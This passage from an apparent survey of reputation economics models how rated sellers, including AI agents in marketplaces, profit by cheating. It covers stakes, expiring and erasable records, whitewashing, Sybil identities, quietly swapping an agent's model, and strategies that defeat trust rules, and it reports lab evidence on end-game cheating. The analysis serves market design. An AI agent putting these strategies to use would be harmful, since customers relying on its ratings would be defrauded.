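In the limiting case, an agent that resets never recovers and stays at a volume of 0.01. If it could rebuild its rating, cheating would be more attractive than it is in the table. The agent with β = 0.95 and a volume of 1 gains 0.65 from cheating after the re-entry cost. Suppose it could return to full volume n periods later, earning nothing in between, and then cheat again. Repeating this cycle is worth 0.65/(1 − βⁿ), which is more than the 1.2 from honest work if n is 15 or less, so patience keeps this agent honest only if a top rating takes more than 15 periods to rebuild.

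For ratings that do move, Gatta and colleagues solved the equation by computer. They set the value of every combination of rating and depth to zero, then repeatedly recalculated each value from the previous round until the values stopped changing. They then measured the share of combinations where cheating is the agent's best choice. This share is smaller when the agent is more patient, and generally smaller when cheating forces the agent to start under a new identity than when it can keep the old one.

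The second finding arises because an agent that keeps its identity also keeps its record, and a single bad score hardly changes a long average. In the limiting case the score does not change at all, so the agent can cheat in every period. With the baseline numbers and the same cost of 0.05 each time, it would do so at any volume above about 0.08, however patient it is. A slow-moving average protects honest agents from the occasional unfair score, but it gives customers little protection unless the marketplace punishes proven cheating in some other way.

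In the model, the best level of effort for an agent that stays honest falls as its rating rises, because an agent with excellent scores has less to gain from improving them. A longer record raises the best level of effort, since better scores attract more business when there is more evidence behind them. An agent with a high score from only a few jobs therefore has the weakest reason to work hard.

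### Stakes and the cost of locked capital

A stake directly reduces the profit from cheating. In the model, the agent deposits a share S of its volume and loses the deposit if it cheats, so it gains only θ − S per unit of volume by cheating. Locking up the deposit costs the agent an amount a per unit deposited in each period, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere. This lowers its honest income per unit of volume to f − aS.

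With the baseline numbers and β = 0.9, a fairly small stake is enough to make cheating unprofitable, even at full volume. The formula gives a stake of about 5.5 percent of volume if locking up the money costs nothing, 7 percent if it costs 2 percent per period, and 11 percent if it costs 5 percent. If the agent cared nothing about the future, the stake would have to be about 59 percent even if locking up the money cost nothing. The stake can be much smaller at β = 0.9 because the threat of losing future business provides most of the deterrence.

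A higher stake can also make cheating more tempting, because it makes honest work less profitable. For an agent with a large volume, this happens when a is greater than 1 − β. Suppose β is 0.95, a is 0.055 and the agent is at full volume. A stake of half the volume reduces the advantage of honesty over cheating from 0.54 to 0.49 and takes almost half of the agent's honest income. Gatta and colleagues show that, in the limiting case, such a stake creates no new positions in which cheating pays, as long as a is less than f. They leave open what happens if the stake costs more than the whole fee, but warn that more agents might cheat because honest work would lose money.

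Stakes have the side effect of lowering quality. An agent with more business has to lock up more money, so it gains less from better scores and puts in less effort. Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on the stake, or accepting assets with few other uses, so that the stake costs honest agents less.

### Customers who foresee the cheating

The customers in this model do not think about the agent's incentives. Their response to a rating, v(F, M), is fixed, and they entrust more to an agent with a better record even when it is certain to cheat. By contrast, the customers in Klein and Leffler's model work out what the firm will do at each price, and nobody ever gets cheated.

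Customers who knew the baseline numbers and a β of 0.9 could protect themselves in two ways. They could keep the agent's total volume at or below 0.45, in which case it would never cheat and any further improvement in its rating would bring it no extra business. Or they could pay it more. Raising the fee from 6 percent to about 6.6 percent would make honesty worthwhile at full volume, and the extra 0.6 percentage points are a form of Klein and Leffler's premium. Exploitation occurs in the model because customers read the rating as a forecast and the fee does not adjust, so the model does not show that high ratings must lead to exploitation.

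Customers can't easily limit the volume on their own. The agent's temptation depends on all the orders it holds at that moment, and one customer usually sees only its own. Even when an agent is already close to the limit, each new customer may think its own small job is safe. A marketplace could solve this by publishing or capping the total value of an agent's open orders.

Some customers may knowingly go above the limit because they think many agents are honest by character. Suppose a customer nets 10 cents for each dollar entrusted on an honest job and loses 70 cents on a dishonest one. Going above the limit is then worthwhile only if at least seven in eight agents are honest by character.

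Customers who become suspicious late can also give an honest agent a reason to cheat. The agent with β = 0.95 stays honest at full volume because its honest trade is worth 1.2. Suppose it learns that half of its customers will leave next period because they have become wary of highly rated agents. Staying honest is now worth only 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.63, while cheating immediately is worth 0.66. Caution works better when customers limit the sums from the start than when they withdraw business from an agent that already holds a lot of their money.

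### Growth and the plateau

The same reasoning applies to an agent's expected growth. Klein and Leffler note that a firm whose customers expect its sales to grow needs a smaller premium than a firm with the same sales today and no growth, because it has more future profit to lose.

If an agent's volume grows by a share g each period, its honest trade, including today's fee, is worth f/(1 − β(1 + g)) for each unit it could seize today, ignoring the re-entry cost and the small volume after a reset. With f = 0.06 and β = 0.9, this is 0.60 without growth and 1.09 if growth of 5 percent continues indefinitely. Cheating yields 0.70 in either case, so the growing agent stays honest, while an agent of the same size that has stopped growing cheats.

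No business grows forever, so it is more realistic to ask whether the agent should cheat now or wait one more period. Waiting brings another fee and a larger sum to seize, but the agent gets that sum later. It is worthwhile if

f + βθg ≥ θ(1 − β).

Growth works like a higher fee. With the baseline numbers and β = 0.9, the agent waits whenever growth exceeds about 1.6 percent per period.

Growth only postpones the cheating. A strategic agent would serve its customers well while its business was growing and cheat when growth slowed, provided its volume was above the limit by then. Growth has to slow eventually in the model of Gatta and colleagues, because neither the rating nor the depth can exceed 1. Customers who arrive during the growth are safe and leave good scores, which help attract the customers who arrive after it slows. An agent that has just reached the top of a ranking can therefore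 be riskier than one that is still climbing, even if its record is better in every respect.

### Reputations that wear out

So far, cheating has been a single event that everyone notices. When honest sellers also get bad ratings by accident, a seller can cheat occasionally without giving itself away. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson (2004) prove in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that, under fairly general conditions, a strategic seller cannot permanently maintain a reputation for being honest by character if buyers see only such noisy results. Buyers eventually learn that the seller is strategic.

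Suppose that 5 percent of honest deliveries receive a bad rating by accident, compared with 40 percent of dishonest ones. Buyers are 99 percent sure that the seller is honest by character, and they think a strategic seller would cheat on one sale in ten. Such a seller would get bad ratings on 8.5 percent of its sales. One more bad rating lowers the buyers' belief only from 99 to 98.3 percent, so cheating once does little harm to the seller's reputation. Over many sales, however, buyers can detect the difference between 5 and 8.5 percent. After about 430 sales by a strategic seller, they would typically think it equally likely to be honest or strategic, and after a thousand they would be almost certain that it is strategic.

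The seller cannot avoid this by always delivering. If buyers expected strategic sellers never to cheat, they would attribute every bad rating to an accident and learn nothing from it. Cheating would then not damage the seller's reputation, so the seller would start to cheat.

The process can take a very long time if the seller is patient. Honest trade can continue afterward because buyers who know the seller is strategic can still threaten to leave, as in the endless game with β above 1/3. But the seller loses the extra benefit that came from buyers' doubt about its character.

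*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) models a market with competent firms, which can choose to make an effort, and inept firms, which cannot. A competent firm makes an effort so that customers will not mistake it for an inept one. Once customers are nearly certain that it is competent, a few bad results hardly change their minds, and the firm has little reason to keep making an effort. The incentive survives if firms sometimes leave the market and new owners take over their names without customers noticing. Customers then never become completely certain that a firm is competent, and a run of bad results always makes them wonder whether the owner has changed.

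An operator that can replace its agent's model without telling anyone creates a similar doubt. This is bad for a customer who gets a worse model under an old score. But it also gives customers a reason to keep checking recent scores, which gives the operator a reason to keep earning good ones.

Mailath and Samuelson also ask who would buy an established name. A competent firm gains most from an average reputation, which it can improve. A very good reputation is more attractive to an inept firm, which can charge high prices until customers notice the decline in quality. If operators can sell rated identities, later customers may therefore trust a buyer who paid for the rating in order to exploit it until it falls.

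## Theory: how rules on records and identities change the incentive

A marketplace decides how much of a seller's history buyers can see and what a seller must do to open a new account. Both decisions affect how much a seller loses by cheating.

### Ratings that expire

eBay's percentage of positive ratings covers only the past twelve months, so a bad mark eventually drops out of it. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, examine a market where each buyer sees only the seller's last few sales. A buyer who finds a dishonest sale among them knows that the seller is strategic. Such buyers trade with it anyway, and they trust it more as the bad mark gets older. The seller will soon have a clean record, which it can use to cheat somebody who does not know its past, and it has to keep delivering to get there. Liu and Skrzypacz call this growing trust a "reputation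 bubble", because informed buyers help to inflate it and an uninformed buyer later pays for it.

The running example can produce such a cycle. Suppose β is 0.9, buyers see the last three results, and each buyer can order any amount up to one unit. Cheating earns the seller an extra 2 per unit but adds a new bad mark to its record. Orders must shrink after a bad mark and grow as the mark ages, or the seller would have no reason to deliver. The table shows order sizes that leave a strategic seller indifferent between delivering and cheating until its record is clean.

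| Honest sales since the last dishonest one | Size of the order | Chance that a strategic seller delivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% of a unit | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 97% | 50% |
| 3 or more (clean record) | 100% | 0% |

With these odds, a strategic seller has a clean record in only one sale out of 15, so most sellers with clean records can be honest even if most sellers in the market are not. A full order to a seller with a clean record is profitable on average if more than one seller in 16 is honest by character, compared with more than half in a one-off sale.

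But the cheating never stops. Just after cheating, a strategic seller's business is still worth 38.5, only slightly less than the 40 it would be worth if the seller always delivered. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Limited Records and Reputation* (2009), proves that the seller's profit has a lower limit throughout the game, not only at the start.

Such cycles also work against trust rules written for software agents. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) prove that a dishonest agent can choose a cycle of building trust and then cheating that exploits four published types of rule indefinitely. Another rule, AER, demands more honest deliveries for the same level of trust after each round of cheating, so no single cycle length works against it forever. A marketplace can apply a rule like AER only if it keeps records of the earlier rounds, so the ratings it uses for this must not expire.

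### Counting bad marks

A marketplace could instead keep every bad mark permanently and show buyers only the total. *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations* (Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser, 2010) studies this rule in a model where the gain from cheating varies from sale to sale and only the seller knows its size. Buyers trust a seller until its marks reach a cutoff, then never trust it again.

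In the running example, let β be 0.95 and let the extra profit from cheating be equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 20. Suppose every dishonest sale gets a mark and no honest one does. Buyers can then tolerate at most three marks.

| Bad marks so far | The seller cheats if the extra profit exceeds | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 45% |
| 1 | 12.5 | 38% |
| 2 | 14.5 | 28% |
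| 3 | (it never cheats) | 0% |

A seller with an empty record can get a few marks without losing its buyers, so it cheats whenever the gain is fairly large. A seller with three marks would lose all its trade if it cheated again. That trade is worth 76 to it today, so it won't cheat for any gain up to 20. The safest seller in this market is therefore the one with the worst record that buyers accept. If buyers accepted a fourth mark, a seller with an empty record would cheat slightly more than half the time, and nobody would buy from it.

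All sellers in this model are alike. If sellers differ in character, a seller with three marks may simply cheat more, and Aperjis and colleagues say this could hide the pattern in real data.

Aperjis and colleagues prove that showing the number of sales as well does not let buyers tolerate any more marks, even though four marks in a thousand sales look better than four in ten. The seller's incentive to cheat depends only on how many more marks it can collect before it loses its trade. If buyers accepted a failure rate of 1 percent, a seller with a thousand clean sales could cheat about ten times in a row without losing a customer.

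Accidental marks also limit how well the rule works. In one example, buyers stop trading at the tenth mark if recording is perfect. If 1 percent of honest deliveries get a mark by mistake, sellers become slightly more careful, so buyers keep trading until the eleventh. If 23 percent or more get one, buyers never trust anyone.

Permanent exclusion is harsh on a seller that had bad luck. Buyers can suspend the seller instead, but they need a record that shows whether the suspension is over, for example by dating each mark. Under Aperjis and colleagues' formula, the suspension in the example above must last at least two sales if every cheated buyer reports, three if 65 percent do and eleven if only 20 percent do. An expiring record must cover at least that many sales. If it covers fewer, buyers in their model never trust anyone, because the model has no sellers that stay honest regardless of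 incentives.

Buyers and sellers may also want different cutoffs. Sellers always prefer the highest one that works. In another example, sellers do best if buyers leave at the fourth mark, while buyers do best if they leave at the first.

### Coarse ratings

Cripps and colleagues proved that a strategic seller's reputation for honesty eventually disappears if buyers can see every noisy result. Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, asks whether a marketplace can prevent this by showing buyers less. In his model, the marketplace sees past results and shows buyers only a rating, which it chooses each period from a limited set.

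On its own, hiding information helps only if buyers think there is some chance that the seller follows a fixed strategy instead of acting strategically. In that case, Ekmekci shows that a suitable set of ratings can keep the seller's expected profit, whatever has happened so far, close to the best it could get by committing to a strategy in advance. With only a few possible ratings, the buyer at sale 1,000 need not have more evidence than the buyer at sale 100. Buyers never become certain which type of seller they face, so the next result still matters to the seller.

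A lasting reputation does not necessarily protect buyers. If the seller in the running example could commit to any rate of honest delivery, it would choose just over half. Buyers would still buy but would barely break even, and the seller would earn nearly 5 per sale instead of 4. Ekmekci also constructs rating systems that make almost all buyers better off and the seller worse off, so the design of the ratings determines who gains.

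### Records that a seller can erase

Some sellers pay unhappy customers to delete their reviews, or threaten to sue them. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, models a strategic seller that can erase each result for less than it saves by cheating. Honest sellers always deliver and never erase anything. Buyers see only the results that remain, and do not know how many are missing or how long the seller has been in the market.

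Buyers in this model still trust a seller with a long record of honest sales, so a strategic seller has some reason to build one. However, if sellers stay in the market long enough, the strategic seller's average profit falls almost to what it would earn without a reputation, even if buyers think strategic sellers are rare. Two effects of erasing together cause this.

A strategic seller can keep its present record by cheating and erasing the bad result, so it delivers only if one more good result adds enough to the value of its later trade. Suppose that erasing costs 1 in the running example and β is 0.9. Cheating and erasing earns 5, which is 1 more than delivering earns, so each good result must add at least 1.11 to the value of later trade. That value can never exceed 50, the value of earning 5 forever. A strategic seller would therefore earn at most 45 good results, and any seller with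 more than 45 would have to be honest.

Erasing also makes buyers distrust short records. A strategic seller that keeps erasing its record looks like an honest newcomer, and the longer sellers stay in the market, the more of these old sellers there are for each real newcomer, so a seller needs a longer record to clear itself of suspicion. Eventually the record it needs is longer than one a strategic seller is willing to build. Most strategic sellers then reveal themselves early by leaving a dishonest sale on their record, after which nobody trusts them.

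According to Pei, buyers end up about as well off as if they had known each seller's type. But a seller that promises never to cheat or erase records gains much less from that promise if buyers even slightly doubt it.

A marketplace could make erasing ratings less useful by publishing the number of completed sales. A seller with 400 sales and 20 ratings would then look different from a newcomer with 20 of each. Aperjis and colleagues show that the number of sales does not help buyers tolerate more bad marks. It can, however, reveal that marks are missing. A gap between sales and ratings would still be weak evidence of erasing where many satisfied buyers leave no rating.

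### The price of a new name

All of these rules assume that the record stays attached to the seller. Jose Such (2013), in *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*, points out that the assumption of lasting identities fails in practice, because an agent with a bad reputation has an obvious reason to abandon its identity and return under a new one. This is called an identity reset, or whitewashing.

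Suppose β is 0.9, new identities are free and buyers trust newcomers fully. A seller that cheats, drops its identity and returns the next month earns 6 every month, worth 60 in total, compared with 40 for honesty. A more patient seller would still earn more by cheating, because it loses no later trade.

Suppose that a new identity costs C, which the seller pays when it returns the next month. Cheating gains 2 today and costs 0.9C, so honesty pays if C is at least 2/0.9, or about 2.22. A month without sales also deters cheating, because the returning cheat would lose a profit of 4, worth 3.6 today.

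An honest newcomer bears the same loss. If every newcomer has to wait a month, an honest newcomer's trade is worth 36 at the start instead of 40, and a buyer also misses a good purchase. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) proves that a market cannot avoid a loss of this kind when identities are free.

In one model, players meet in random pairs, and either player can cheat the other. After each round, a fixed share of players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every identity. If identities were permanent, players could trust newcomers at once, because they could punish any cheater in the next round. When identities are free, a cheater can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating forever as soon as anybody cheats, but then one mistyped command would end all cooperation.

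A sturdier convention is for newcomers to "pay dues". A newcomer cooperates in its first round even if its established partner cheats it, and established players treat it well afterwards. If 10 percent of players leave in each round, the dues reduce the total gain from cooperation by about 5 percent. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other convention does noticeably better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Established players must expect more from the future than newcomers do, or they would cheat and come back as newcomers. Since somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, players cannot distrust newcomers only in the rounds after an offence.

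To keep the dues no larger than necessary, Friedman and Resnick apply them only part of the time. In the running example, a 56 percent chance of having to wait a month would be enough. A discount wastes less than a waiting period. If a newcomer sells its first unit for 5.78 instead of 8, it gives up the required 2.22, but the buyer receives that amount and no sale is lost. Shapiro's sellers similarly accept early losses to earn a good name. But according to *Harvesting Ratings*, low early prices inflate newcomers' ratings, so consumers may be reluctant to buy from a newcomer even when its rating is good.

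Larger orders require much higher dues. Cheating on an order for ten units brings an extra 20, so deterring it takes either a fee of about 22 or eight months without sales. An honest operator with a β of 0.5 would earn only 8 in total, and so would stay away. Friedman and Resnick similarly point out that a fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating may keep poor ones out.

Free resets also harm buyers and newcomers in the model from *Seller Reputation and Trust in Pre-Trade Communication* (Jullien and Park, 2011). Sellers differ in ability, meaning how often they have good items to sell, and they may lie about an item's quality. If restarting is free, less able sellers lie more often at every level of reputation. Real newcomers start with a lower reputation because buyers can't tell them from restarted sellers. More able sellers can recover faster, though, because buyers give them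 more credit for admitting that an item is bad.

### One name for life

Friedman and Resnick also propose a way to avoid the dues. An issuer gives each person only one identity for each marketplace. Sellers may still trade under ordinary identities, but buyers distrust those, so honest sellers have no reason to use them.

The issuer does not need to know which pseudonym belongs to which person. Friedman and Resnick compare the process to using an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a chosen pseudonym on a letter, seals it in the envelope, and signs the outside. The issuer checks that this person has not applied before and then signs the envelope too, and the carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter. Blind signatures, a cryptographic technique, do the same electronically.

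For AI agents, the issuer would have to limit identities per operator rather than per program. Otherwise an operator could get another identity by starting a new copy of its agent. A company could also set up subsidiaries to apply separately, so the issuer would need to know who controls each applicant. These checks would cost money, even though the identity itself would still be free.

### Selling a name and changing what is behind it

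A seller can also sell its good name. According to Friedman and Resnick, Tadelis shows in a 1999 paper that skilled sellers may sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes a name less informative but not worthless. They also report his finding, in a 2000 paper, that the chance to sell a name privately keeps a seller honest until the seller leaves.

If a newcomer must give up 2.22 in dues, it would pay up to 2.22 for an established name that spares it the dues. For a seller leaving the market, selling its name for 2.22 next month is worth 2 today, the same amount it would gain by cheating in its last sale. The dues that deter identity resets can therefore also make honesty worthwhile in a seller's last sale.

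This depends on customers not noticing the change of owner. If the marketplace announced it, they would treat the new owner as a newcomer, and the old one would have nothing to sell. But when a name brings a lot of business at once, secrecy can let a cheat outbid an honest buyer, because a top-rated identity can be worth more to an owner that cheats immediately than to an honest one, as in the model of Gatta and colleagues at a β of 0.9.

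An operator can make a similar change without selling anything, by connecting a different model to the same rated identity. Suppose an agent has 1,000 ratings, 95 percent of them positive, and its operator switches to a cheaper model whose ratings are 60 percent positive. After fifty more jobs, the lifetime average is still 93 percent, while the average of the last fifty is 60 percent. Customers who look at recent results would notice the drop much sooner. Three or more bad ratings in ten jobs would occur about 1 percent of the time with the old model, but 83 percent with the new one.

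Customers therefore need recent ratings to notice that a model has changed, but they also need old ratings so that past offences still count. A registry can keep the full record and mark the dates on which the model or the owner changed. Customers could then give older ratings less weight without ignoring them. An operator that switches to a worse model has an incentive not to report the switch, so the registry would have to check the model itself or watch for sudden drops in ratings. Disclosing a change of owner informs customers but weakens the departing owner's reason to stay honest, so the registry has to choose between the two.

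### Strategies for cheating a rating system

Real buyers and marketplaces rarely solve such models, and usually use a fixed rule to turn ratings into choices. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested whether sellers could defeat five rules that researchers had designed for software agents.

In the rule by Tran and Cohen, buyers rely on their own experience. The Beta system adds up the honest and dishonest sales that all buyers report. In TRAVOS and the rule by Yu and Singh, buyers use their own experience first and consult other buyers if they have too little of it. Basic Trunits, an earlier design by Kerr and Cohen, gives each seller a balance of trust units. For every sale, the seller must set aside units in proportion to the price until the buyer reports. If the sale was honest, the seller's balance grows. If it was dishonest, the seller loses the units it set aside.

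The simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a planned strategy. Buyers paid at once but learned only after 14 days whether the seller had cheated them. An honest seller kept 25 percent of the price as profit, while a seller who cheated shipped nothing and kept the full price. The table gives a cheating seller's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's over the second half of a 1,000-day run.

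| Strategy | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating at random | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Cheating before ratings arrive | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
| Small honest sales, large dishonest ones | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
| Cheating and re-entering | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| Many identities, all honest | 332 | 307 | 318 | 492 | 521 |

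Most of the rules worked against random cheating, which researchers usually used to test them, but each failed against several of the planned strategies. The exact percentages depend on the set-up, in which two thirds of the sellers were not honest and buyers always chose the seller with the best score. In other respects, Kerr and Cohen made the market easy to protect, since buyers always reported truthfully and the attackers did not try to tune their strategies.

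A seller that exploits delayed ratings takes many orders before the first complaint arrives. In Kerr and Cohen's version, it delivers for 45 days, cheats for 15 and opens a new account. The direct remedy is to limit how many orders can await a rating at once. Basic Trunits does this by preventing the same units from securing two sales. In the running example at β = 0.9, a seller that normally fills one order a month stays honest with up to six orders awaiting a rating and cheats with seven. Basic Trunits still did badly against Kerr and Cohen's version of the strategy because every new account received some free units.

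First-round opportunism works when buyers know only their own experience, because a cheat can find a new victim for each sale. Shared ratings are the remedy. Without them, cheats can make high profits, as they did under Tran and Cohen's rule.

Rules that count every sale equally give a seller an incentive to deliver on many small sales and cheat on a large one. A seller with nine honest sales of one unit and one dishonest sale of ten has a 90 percent positive rating if every sale counts equally. The rating falls to 47 percent (9 out of 19) if the marketplace weights each sale by its value. Basic Trunits, which uses value-weighted units, kept the profits of sellers who cheated this way to about a third of an honest seller's.

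Weighting by value does not stop a seller from making large honest sales and then cheating. Kerr and Cohen also describe "surplus trust", which arises when an honest seller's balance grows faster than its business, leaving extra units it can use to cheat. Weighting by value also encourages an operator to trade with itself at high stated prices, unless the marketplace charges a fee proportional to the price.

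No way of combining ratings stops a seller from cheating and re-entering under a new identity, because its ratings stay with the old one. The cheats in the simulation also advertised every product, including ones they could not make, so buyers had trouble finding the honest sellers. The remedies are to impose a cost on newcomers or to limit each seller to one identity for life.

The same remedies apply to Sybil identities, which are many identities secretly run by one party. If one seller offers a product through nine accounts and a rival offers it through one, a buyer who chooses an account at random picks the first seller nine times out of ten. The sellers in the last row of the table never cheated a buyer, but took most of the honest sellers' trade this way.

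An attacker does not need to know which rule a marketplace uses. Kerr and Cohen let sellers run the cheating strategies at the same time through separate accounts, except the one that uses many honest identities. These sellers earned between about 3 and 68 times as much as honest ones, because a failed strategy left them with nothing worse than an unused account.

Cheating just before leaving the marketplace is the hardest strategy to prevent. Sirur and Muller (2022), in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, find that cheating before ratings arrive works well for a seller that is about to leave. Holding each payment until the buyer has checked the work removes the gain from cheating that the buyer can detect in time. For defects that appear later, the seller needs something else to lose, such as a stake or a name that it can sell.

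## Evidence from human players and online sellers

Laboratory experiments can test how a known last exchange affects trust, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and tells both players how many rounds they will play. Most use the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players can cheat, rather than a sale, in which only the seller can. If the players are certain that both care only about money, backward induction predicts cheating in every round. The 1982 reputation models instead predict cooperation until near the end.

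### Learning to cheat first

Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had 35 economics and business students play 25 games of ten rounds each. Students played each game with one anonymous partner and then switched to another. In each round, both players earned 60 pfennigs if both cooperated and 10 if both cheated. If only one cheated, that player earned 145 and the other lost 50. Two players who follow backward induction earn 100 pfennigs each per game, while two who always cooperate earn 600.

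The students ended up between these extremes, but only after several games. In the third game, only 4 of 18 pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then, once one player cheated, both cheated until the end. In the last five games, 96 percent of pairs did so.

With more experience, the students also planned to cheat earlier. Selten and Stoecker recorded the round in which each student intended to start cheating, using 11 for students who did not intend to cheat at all. The average fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25. The students played in six separate groups, and the average fell in every group, though it ended at 5.5 in one and 9.0 in another.

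The payoffs explain the direction of this change. A student who expects the partner to start cheating in round 10 earns 9 × 60 + 10 = 550 pfennigs by also waiting until round 10, but 8 × 60 + 145 + 10 = 635 by starting in round 9. If partners learn to expect cheating in round 9, they do better to start in round 8. The first player to start a round earlier gains, but if both start in round 8, each earns only 450.

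Selten and Stoecker explain the students' behaviour with a simple learning rule. Students whose partner cheated first will sometimes plan to cheat one round earlier in the next game. Students who cheated first will sometimes wait one round longer, because they may have stopped cooperating too soon. Only 21 of 585 observed responses went in a direction that the rule excludes. By this account, the students reacted to what their last partner had done rather than working backwards from round 10. The 1982 models do not explain the slow start, since they predict the same pattern from the first game.

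The figures for intended cheating are partly estimates. In 198 of 621 cases the partner cheated first, so the student's choices did not show what the student had planned. Selten and Stoecker learned the plan from the student's written reasons in 84 of these cases and inferred it in the rest from other answers and earlier behaviour.

### Why the evidence seemed to conflict

In some later experiments, by contrast, players seemed to start cheating later as they gained experience. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five of these experiments, with 340 players in total. In Andreoni and Miller's 1993 experiment, the average round in which somebody first cheated rose from 1.5 in the first game to 5.5 in the last.

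According to Embrey and colleagues, this average mixes two kinds of learning. Beginners often cheat in an early round and then try to cooperate again. With practice, most settle on a threshold strategy. They cooperate until a chosen round, or until their partner cheats, and then cheat until the end. Across the five experiments, the share of play that fits such a strategy rose from 52 percent in the first game to 79 percent in the last. The average first round of cheating moves later as erratic early cheating disappears, even while players with a threshold strategy are moving their chosen round earlier.

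Embrey and colleagues then ran their own experiment with students at New York University, who played 20 or 30 games and changed partners after each one. Both players earned 51 points for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual cheating. In the easy version, a player who cheated a cooperator earned 63 and the cooperator earned 22. In the hard version, these payoffs were 87 and 5. Each game lasted four or eight rounds.

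In the easy game with eight rounds, first-round cooperation rose from 80 percent in the first 15 games to 88 percent in the rest, but cooperation also broke down sooner. It fell sharply after about six rounds in the early games and after four or five in the last games. Among pairs that got through the first round without cheating, the round in which cheating most often began came one round earlier with every ten games.

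### What makes players start by cooperating

Embrey and colleagues propose that longer games produce more cooperation because they make it more worthwhile to risk trusting a partner. People often assume instead that the cause is players' difficulty in reasoning backwards through many rounds.

In the easy game with eight rounds and only two strategies, a player either cheats throughout or cooperates until the partner cheats and then cheats until the end. Against a cooperative partner, cooperating earns 8 × 51 = 408 points and cheating throughout earns 63 + 7 × 39 = 336, so cooperation gains 72. Against a partner who always cheats, cooperating in the first round loses 39 − 22 = 17. Cooperation is better if the chance of a cooperative partner is more than 17/(17 + 72), or about 19 percent.

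With four rounds, the possible loss is still 17 but the possible gain falls to 24, so the required chance rises to 41 percent. The hard game with eight rounds requires the same 41 percent. In the hard game with four rounds, cooperation never earns more than cheating throughout, even if the partner is certain to cooperate. The table compares these requirements with players' choices in games 16 to 30.

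| Game | Required chance of a cooperative partner | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |

The two middle rows test the common assumption. The hard game has twice as many rounds to reason through, but first-round cooperation was not significantly higher than in the short easy game. With three sessions of each game, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the payoffs account for much more of the variation in the table than the number of steps in the reasoning does.

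If people cooperated mainly because they couldn't reason backwards from the end of the game, better reasoners would trust each other less and stop cooperating. But if cooperating is a reasonable bet on the partner, a more capable player will make the same bet as long as enough partners are likely to cooperate.

Thirty games were too few to show whether cooperation would disappear, so Embrey and colleagues estimated how each player learned and used the estimates to simulate 1,000 games. In the easy game with eight rounds, first-round cooperation stayed above 80 percent, but by the thousandth game cooperation had fallen to 20 percent in round 4 and 1 percent in round 8. In the other three games, overall cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. When they gave the simulated players from the easy eight-round game the hard payoffs, cooperation also fell below 10 percent, in fewer than 50 games.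 The payoffs therefore mattered more than differences in how the groups learned.

Mao and co-workers, whose results Embrey and colleagues summarise, had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. Initially, cheating began earlier in the games as people played more of them, but cooperation had mostly levelled off by the end of the first week. About 40 percent of the players never cheated first, even though this cost them a significant amount of money. This is stronger evidence about long experience than a simulation based on 30 games, and it suggests that the unravelling can stop.

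### Doubt about the partner

The players in Mao's experiment who never cheated first resemble the honest sellers in the 1982 models. In the running example, a buyer faces a risk only in the last two sales if he thinks 40 percent of sellers are honest by character, and in the last seven if he thinks 1 percent are. The comparison is loose because these players were returning their partner's cooperation. They might not have delivered honestly to a stranger who had already paid and could do nothing about it. Embrey and colleagues found nobody in their experiment who cooperated regardless of what the partner did.

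Andreoni and Miller tested how doubt about a partner affects cooperation. One group of players knew they had a 50 percent chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat. A second group had a 0.1 percent chance of facing the computer, and a third always faced a person. A fourth group played 200 single rounds, each with a new partner. Players with the 50 percent chance cooperated most, and those in single rounds cooperated least.

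These results fit the prediction that more doubt about the partner's motives sustains more cooperation. A 0.1 percent chance of facing the computer made no significant difference compared with always facing a person. Players probably had their own doubts about other people that were much larger than one in a thousand.

In a 2005 experiment, Dal Bó compared games that lasted a fixed number of rounds to games that ended at random but had the same expected length. As the theory predicts, first-round cooperation was much higher in the games that ended at random.

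### Records that a partner can see

In most of these experiments, a player who cheats one partner is then matched with another who doesn't know about it. A rating would reveal the cheating, so experiments in which players can see each other's past behaviour are closer to a marketplace. Embrey and colleagues describe two such experiments.

In an experiment by Cox and co-workers (2015), one player moved before the other in each round. In some games, the first mover could see how the second mover had behaved in an earlier experiment. Players cooperated more in these games. Standard reputation models predict the opposite, because a selfish player whose record reveals its motives has nothing left to gain by imitating an honest one.

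Cox and co-workers explain this by assuming that players cooperate until a chosen round and don't think very hard about their partner's reasoning. A partner's record can help such players even if it contains some cheating. If it shows that the partner usually cooperates until round 8 of 10, the first mover can trust them for most of the game and be careful in the last rounds. A single average score would not show when the cheating happened.

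In the second experiment, Kamei and Putterman (2015) let players choose their partners and varied how much of each player's history the others could see. Cooperation still fell at the end of each game. But when enough of the history was visible, players learned to build a record of cooperation because it helped them in later games, and overall cooperation increased with experience. A player who cheated in the last round of one game risked losing good partners in the next.

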